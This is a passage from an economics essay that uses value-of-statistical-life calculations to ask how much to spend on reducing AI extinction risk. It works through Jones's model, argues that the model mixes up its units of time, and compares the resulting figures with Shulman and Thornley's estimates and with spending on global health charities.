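The number of years she has left would multiply both sides, so it cancels. With today's consumption as the unit, her flow utility is v, and the risk costs her vδ for each year of life. This has to equal the utility she loses by consuming less:

[(1 − α)^(1−γ) − 1]/(γ − 1) = vδ

Solving for α gives her willingness to pay:

α = 1 − [1 + (γ−1)vδ]^(−1/(γ−1)), if γ is not 1

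α = 1 − e^(−vδ), if γ is 1

The table uses a v of 6.

| Risk removed | Simple multiplication, vδ | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 5.8% | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 45% | 37.5% | 33% |
| 50% | 300% | 95% | 75% | 62% |
| 100% | 600% | 99.8% | 86% | 72% |

In the bottom row, she pays until she reaches the consumption floor, which is one-seventh of today's consumption when γ is 2.

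For a 1 percent risk, multiplying the risk by v gives an almost exact answer, and curvature hardly matters. Curvature had a huge effect on the risk cutoffs because those depend on how much people gain from becoming many times richer. A small payment leaves people only slightly below their current consumption, and the VSL already reflects how they value money at that level. The intercept matters much more. With γ at 2, raising v from 6 to 12 nearly doubles the payment for removing a 1 percent risk, from 5.7 to 10.7 percent of consumption. For a 10 percent risk, it raises the payment from 37.5 to 54.5 percent.

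### Paying out of a much richer future

The formula applies when consumption is constant. If AI makes people rich, they can give up a much larger share of their consumption, because most of the payments come when money matters less to them. With logarithmic utility, a growth rate g and a discount rate ρ, the exponent changes from −vδ to −(v + g/ρ)δ. For example, growth of 30 percent a year and a discount rate of 3 percent add 10 to v.

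Growiec and Prettner use these rates to calculate what a planner would pay for AI that is certain to be safe. With logarithmic utility, removing a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction is worth 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever. Avoiding certain extinction in 100 years is worth 92 percent. If countries shared the cost in proportion to their consumption, the United States would pay $17.3 trillion a year, or 64 percent of its GDP.

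They report these figures only for logarithmic utility, since with a higher γ the planner would either refuse to build AI or pay almost everything to make it safe. This is largely because they treat death as being as bad as living at subsistence, which implies a v of 10.8 with logarithmic utility, 430 with γ at 1.5 and 47,000 with γ at 2. The table applies their growth and discount rates to both their v and a v of 6.

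| Curvature γ | 1% risk, their v | 1% risk, v = 6 | 10% risk, their v | 10% risk, v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 15% | 87.5% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 99.5% | 34% | over 99.9% | 91% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 43% | over 99.9% | 88% |

For a 10 percent risk, willingness to pay is very high with either calibration. For a 1 percent risk and a γ above 1, it is either about a third of consumption or practically all of it, depending on the intercept.

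Giving up these shares of consumption would be less painful than it sounds. If consumption grew by 30 percent a year, someone who gave up 87.5 percent of it would be back at today's standard of living within eight years. But because of that growth, most of the money would arrive too late. Growiec and Prettner argue that researchers have to solve the safety problem before AI takes over, when the world would still be about as rich as it is now.

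### Paying within a few years

If people have to pay sooner, each year's sacrifice is larger and hurts more. For someone with L years left who pays for n of them, vδL/n replaces vδ in the formula. The table shows what removing a 1 percent risk is worth to a person with 40 years left who consumes $40,000 a year, assuming γ = 2, v = 6 and no growth or discounting.

| Years of payment | Share given up each year | Total payment |
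|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | $28,000 |
| 10 | 19% | $77,000 |
| 40 | 5.7% | $91,000 |

Simple multiplication would give $96,000 in every row. Americans' total payment could come close to that figure if they could borrow against the future to pay for safety, but their limit would be less than a third of it if they had to find the money in one year.

In June 2020, Hall and colleagues used the one-year version to calculate how much consumption Americans should be willing to give up to avoid the deaths from Covid-19. They set v to 6 and γ to 2, and estimated that the average victim would lose 14.5 years of life. With a death rate of 0.81 percent, this gives 70.5 percent of a year's consumption (0.0081 × 6 × 14.5), which falls to 41 percent after accounting for curvature. With a death rate of 0.44 percent, accounting for curvature lowers the result from 38 to 28 percent.

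The 41 percent figure changes little with v, falling to 37 percent if v is 5 and rising to 45 percent if v is 7. Assumptions about the victims mattered more to the estimates economists published that spring. Hall and colleagues valued the lives at risk at $6.1 trillion, while Luigi Zingales arrived at $65 trillion by assuming almost three times as many deaths, 50 lost years per victim and no curvature.

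Avoiding a 0.81 percent risk of extinction would be worth more than avoiding the pandemic, because extinction threatens people of all ages equally. If the average person has 40 years left to live, society should be willing to give up 66 percent of a year's consumption to avoid the extinction risk, compared with 41 percent for the pandemic.

Jones uses the actual response to Covid-19 as a benchmark for AI. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP while facing a death rate of about 0.3 percent, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. He concedes there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. A deeper problem with the comparison is that the 0.3 percent died despite the response. The lost output bought a reduction in other deaths, and the size of that reduction is unknown.

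### Jones's model of spending on AI safety

Willingness to pay is an upper limit on how much to spend. Someone who would pay $100,000 to remove a risk should not spend that much on research that barely reduces it, so Jones also includes the effectiveness of spending in the calculation.

In his model, people divide their income between consumption c and AI safety x for a period of several years. At the end of the period, humanity dies out with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. Let V be the discounted utility of the life that survivors have left. Spending is at its best level when

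u′(c) = −δ′(x)·V

The left side is the utility people lose by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by what they would lose by dying. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, and η is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, the same condition is

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V/(u′(c)c)

The intercept ū doesn't affect marginal utility, so it doesn't change how much utility is lost by spending. It affects how much is worth spending only through V, the value of remaining life. With γ = 2, 40 years left, no discounting, and today's consumption as the unit, V = 40 × (ū − 1). Raising ū by 1 therefore increases the value of a life by 40 years of today's consumption.

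Jones takes the last term of the equation directly from the VSL, so he doesn't need to solve for ū. The VSL makes a remaining life worth about 180 years of consumption. For a rough lower bound, he multiplies 180 by a risk of 1 percent and an η of 0.01. The result is 0.018, which suggests spending 1.8 percent of GDP.

In the main results, the ten years before the danger arrives and a discount rate of 1 percent reduce the value of a life from 180 to about 120 years of consumption. Unlimited spending could cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and spending one year's GDP would cut it to 0.75 percent. The table shows the model's optimal annual spending over the ten years, as a share of GDP.

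| Assumption | Recommended share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% |
| VSL of $15 million | 20.2% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can eliminate at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5% |
| Future generations count | 29.5% |

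The last row adds a future population as large as the present one, with each future life worth twice as much as the remaining life of a 40-year-old today. More effective spending can lower the recommended amount, as in the second-to-last row, because society gets most of the available safety for less money.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs. The VSL ranged from $5 million to $15 million, the extinction risk from 0 to 2 percent, and the share of that risk that spending could eliminate from 0 to 100 percent. Recommended spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. When he let the risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP.

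Halving the VSL has the same effect as halving the risk, because the model multiplies the two. But people disagree far more about the risk. Most of the VSLs in official use or in recent reviews are within a factor of three of each other, while the estimates of the probability of AI doom that Growiec and Prettner list range from below 0.01 percent to above 95 percent. The runs in which optimal spending is zero combine low risk with ineffective spending. The VSL doesn't explain them, because with everything else at its baseline value, it would have to fall below about $2.4 million for optimal spending to be zero.

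The curvature of utility, γ, matters little here, as it did for small payments. With the value of life held fixed, lowering γ from 2 to 1 would raise the baseline from 15.8 percent to 18 percent, and raising γ to 3 would lower it to 14.2 percent.

### An error in the model's units

These percentages are too high. According to Jones's slides from August 2025, spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent at baseline. If a life is worth $7.5 million when the danger arrives, that reduction is worth $18,750 per person. A year's GDP in the model is $56,000 per person, because Jones treats GDP and consumption as equal. Spending a year's GDP therefore costs about three times what it is worth, yet optimal spending in the model is almost 1.6 years' GDP over the decade.

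The mistake comes from mixing years with ten-year periods. Jones values a life at about 120 years of consumption. But the model's unit of time is the whole decade before the danger arrives, so giving up 15.8 percent of consumption for ten years is counted as if it lasted only one. Measured in decades of consumption, a life is worth about 12. With 12 in place of 120, the recommendation is zero in the baseline and in every other row of the table except the last, where it falls from 29.5 to 4.9 percent.

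The correction divides the value of life by ten. Since the model multiplies this value by the risk, Jones's results are correct for a risk ten times as high as the one he assumed. For example, his 15.8 percent is correct for an extinction risk of 10 percent instead of 1 percent. The next table gives the corrected results, with his other baseline assumptions unchanged.

| Extinction risk | VSL of $5 million | VSL of $10 million | VSL of $15 million |
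|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 8.3% | 12.7% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 15.8% | 20.2% |
| 20% | 15.8% | 23.2% | 27.4% |

Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. If they are right, spending a large share of GDP is still justified. But the correction undermines his claim that a 1 percent risk is enough to justify it. In his main simulations, where the risk never exceeds 2 percent, I estimate that the optimal spending would be zero in more than four-fifths of the runs, rather than a third.

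The VSL matters most near the point where spending becomes worthwhile. With a 5 percent risk, tripling the VSL raises recommended spending from 0.6 to 12.7 percent of GDP. With a 1 percent risk, spending is worthwhile only if the VSL exceeds $23.6 million. No American agency uses a figure that high, though the life-satisfaction evidence from Swedish lottery winners implied a VSL of $21 million to $30 million.

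### How much safety the first dollars buy

In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the right amount "is way bigger than anything we're spending now". He put it at 1 percent of US GDP or more, over $310 billion a year. Even with an extinction risk of only 1 percent, a smaller increase in spending could be worthwhile if the first dollars do much more good than later ones.

Jones's slides end with a figure of $100 billion. Spending that much is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 1 in 23,000, or 0.0043 percentage points, counting only American lives and valuing each at $7.5 million in ten years' time, discounted at 1 percent a year. At Jones's baseline, it would lower the risk by only a quarter of that. In his formula, returns diminish slowly, so the first $100 billion is hardly more effective than the next. This may be too pessimistic for a field that has had little money so far,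 but nobody has measured the returns.

Shulman and Thornley assume that their $400 billion package against catastrophes would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Per dollar, that is about 22 times the effect that Jones assumes at the start of his curve. They defend the number by asking the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that match everything we know about ours. They think the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them, which is plausible but remains a judgment.

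The package would cost each American only about $1,200 over ten years, so we can multiply the VSL by the reduction in risk and ignore the curvature of utility. On the paper's cautious assumptions, including a discount rate of 7 percent, the benefits exceed the costs if the VSL is at least $4.3 million. With a discount rate of 3 percent and the paper's best guess that the package would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, a VSL of $600,000 would be enough. Valuing a year of healthy life at only $100,000, less than two years' consumption, still gives benefits of $412 billion on the cautious assumptions.

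The value of life therefore hardly affects whether this package is worthwhile. If the package cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points instead of 0.1, the cautious version would need a VSL of $43 million, far above any official figure. The case for AI safety is also less certain than the total suggests, because at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise would go to AI, and most of the rest would go to preventing pandemics.

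### Putting a price on future generations

Economists and legal scholars were using the value of life to argue for more spending on extinction risks long before Jones. Richard Posner did so in *Catastrophe* (2004), and Jason Matheny in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007). Shulman and Thornley object to counting the lives of future generations, as arguments like Matheny's do, and then applying the thresholds that governments use for saving people alive today.

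Suppose extinction would prevent 100 billion future lives of 70 years each, and a government would pay $50,000 for a year of life. Without discounting, reducing the risk by one in a million would be worth $350 billion. Taxpayers' willingness to pay for their own safety cannot justify that sum, because they might pay much less to ensure that strangers are born in the distant future. Shulman and Thornley argue that most citizens would reject a policy of funding every project whose cost could be justified this way.

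They would instead ask citizens how much they would pay to benefit future generations and add that amount. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on measures such as refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. They also calculate that about 80 percent of the American life-years their package would save belong to people already alive. Those years are worth $517 billion on the cautious assumptions, so the package would be worth its cost even if future people counted for nothing.

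### Whether the money would save more lives elsewhere

A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post about Jones's paper, objects that the best charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000. That is 1/2,000 of the VSL Jones uses. The commenter argues that if the aim is to save as many lives as possible, the same money would do far more good through those charities, and with much less uncertainty.

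Impatient_Longtermist replies that Jones is addressing policymakers, and so follows the standard method of counting only American lives at the usual value. This is a fair answer for US policy. The government doesn't compare spending on road safety or clean air with spending on malaria nets either, and Americans could pay for AI safety by consuming less instead of cutting foreign aid. But the reply doesn't apply to a philanthropist, or to a planner who cares equally about everyone.

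The relevant number for them is the cost of saving a life through AI safety, and the VSL is only the most that an American would pay. A global catastrophe, as Shulman and Thornley define it, would kill at least 5 billion people. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save 5 million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. If the reduction is 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more likely, the cost falls to $16,000. The charities are still cheaper, but by a factor of 3 to 16 rather than 2,000.

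The comparison also depends on how much has already been spent. With 8 billion lives at stake, $100 billion of AI safety work would have to cut the extinction risk by 0.25 percentage points to match $5,000 per life saved. According to Impatient_Longtermist, the world spent just over $100 million on AI safety in 2024. Another $100 million would have to cut the risk by only 1 in 400,000. A modest increase could therefore save more lives per dollar than the charities, even if spending 1 percent of GDP would not.

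But the charities couldn't spend such large sums at their current cost per life saved. At $5,000 per life, $310 billion would save 62 million lives a year, about as many as the number of people who die worldwide from all causes. The cost of saving another life would rise long before spending reached that level.

A calibrated utility function can also distort the comparison. With γ at 2, a child who grows up to consume $1,000 a year is below the consumption floor, so saving her would count as a loss in the model. With logarithmic utility, if she lives another 60 years, she instead has almost 60 percent as much utility ahead of her as an American with 40 years left. Saving her costs a tiny fraction of an American VSL.
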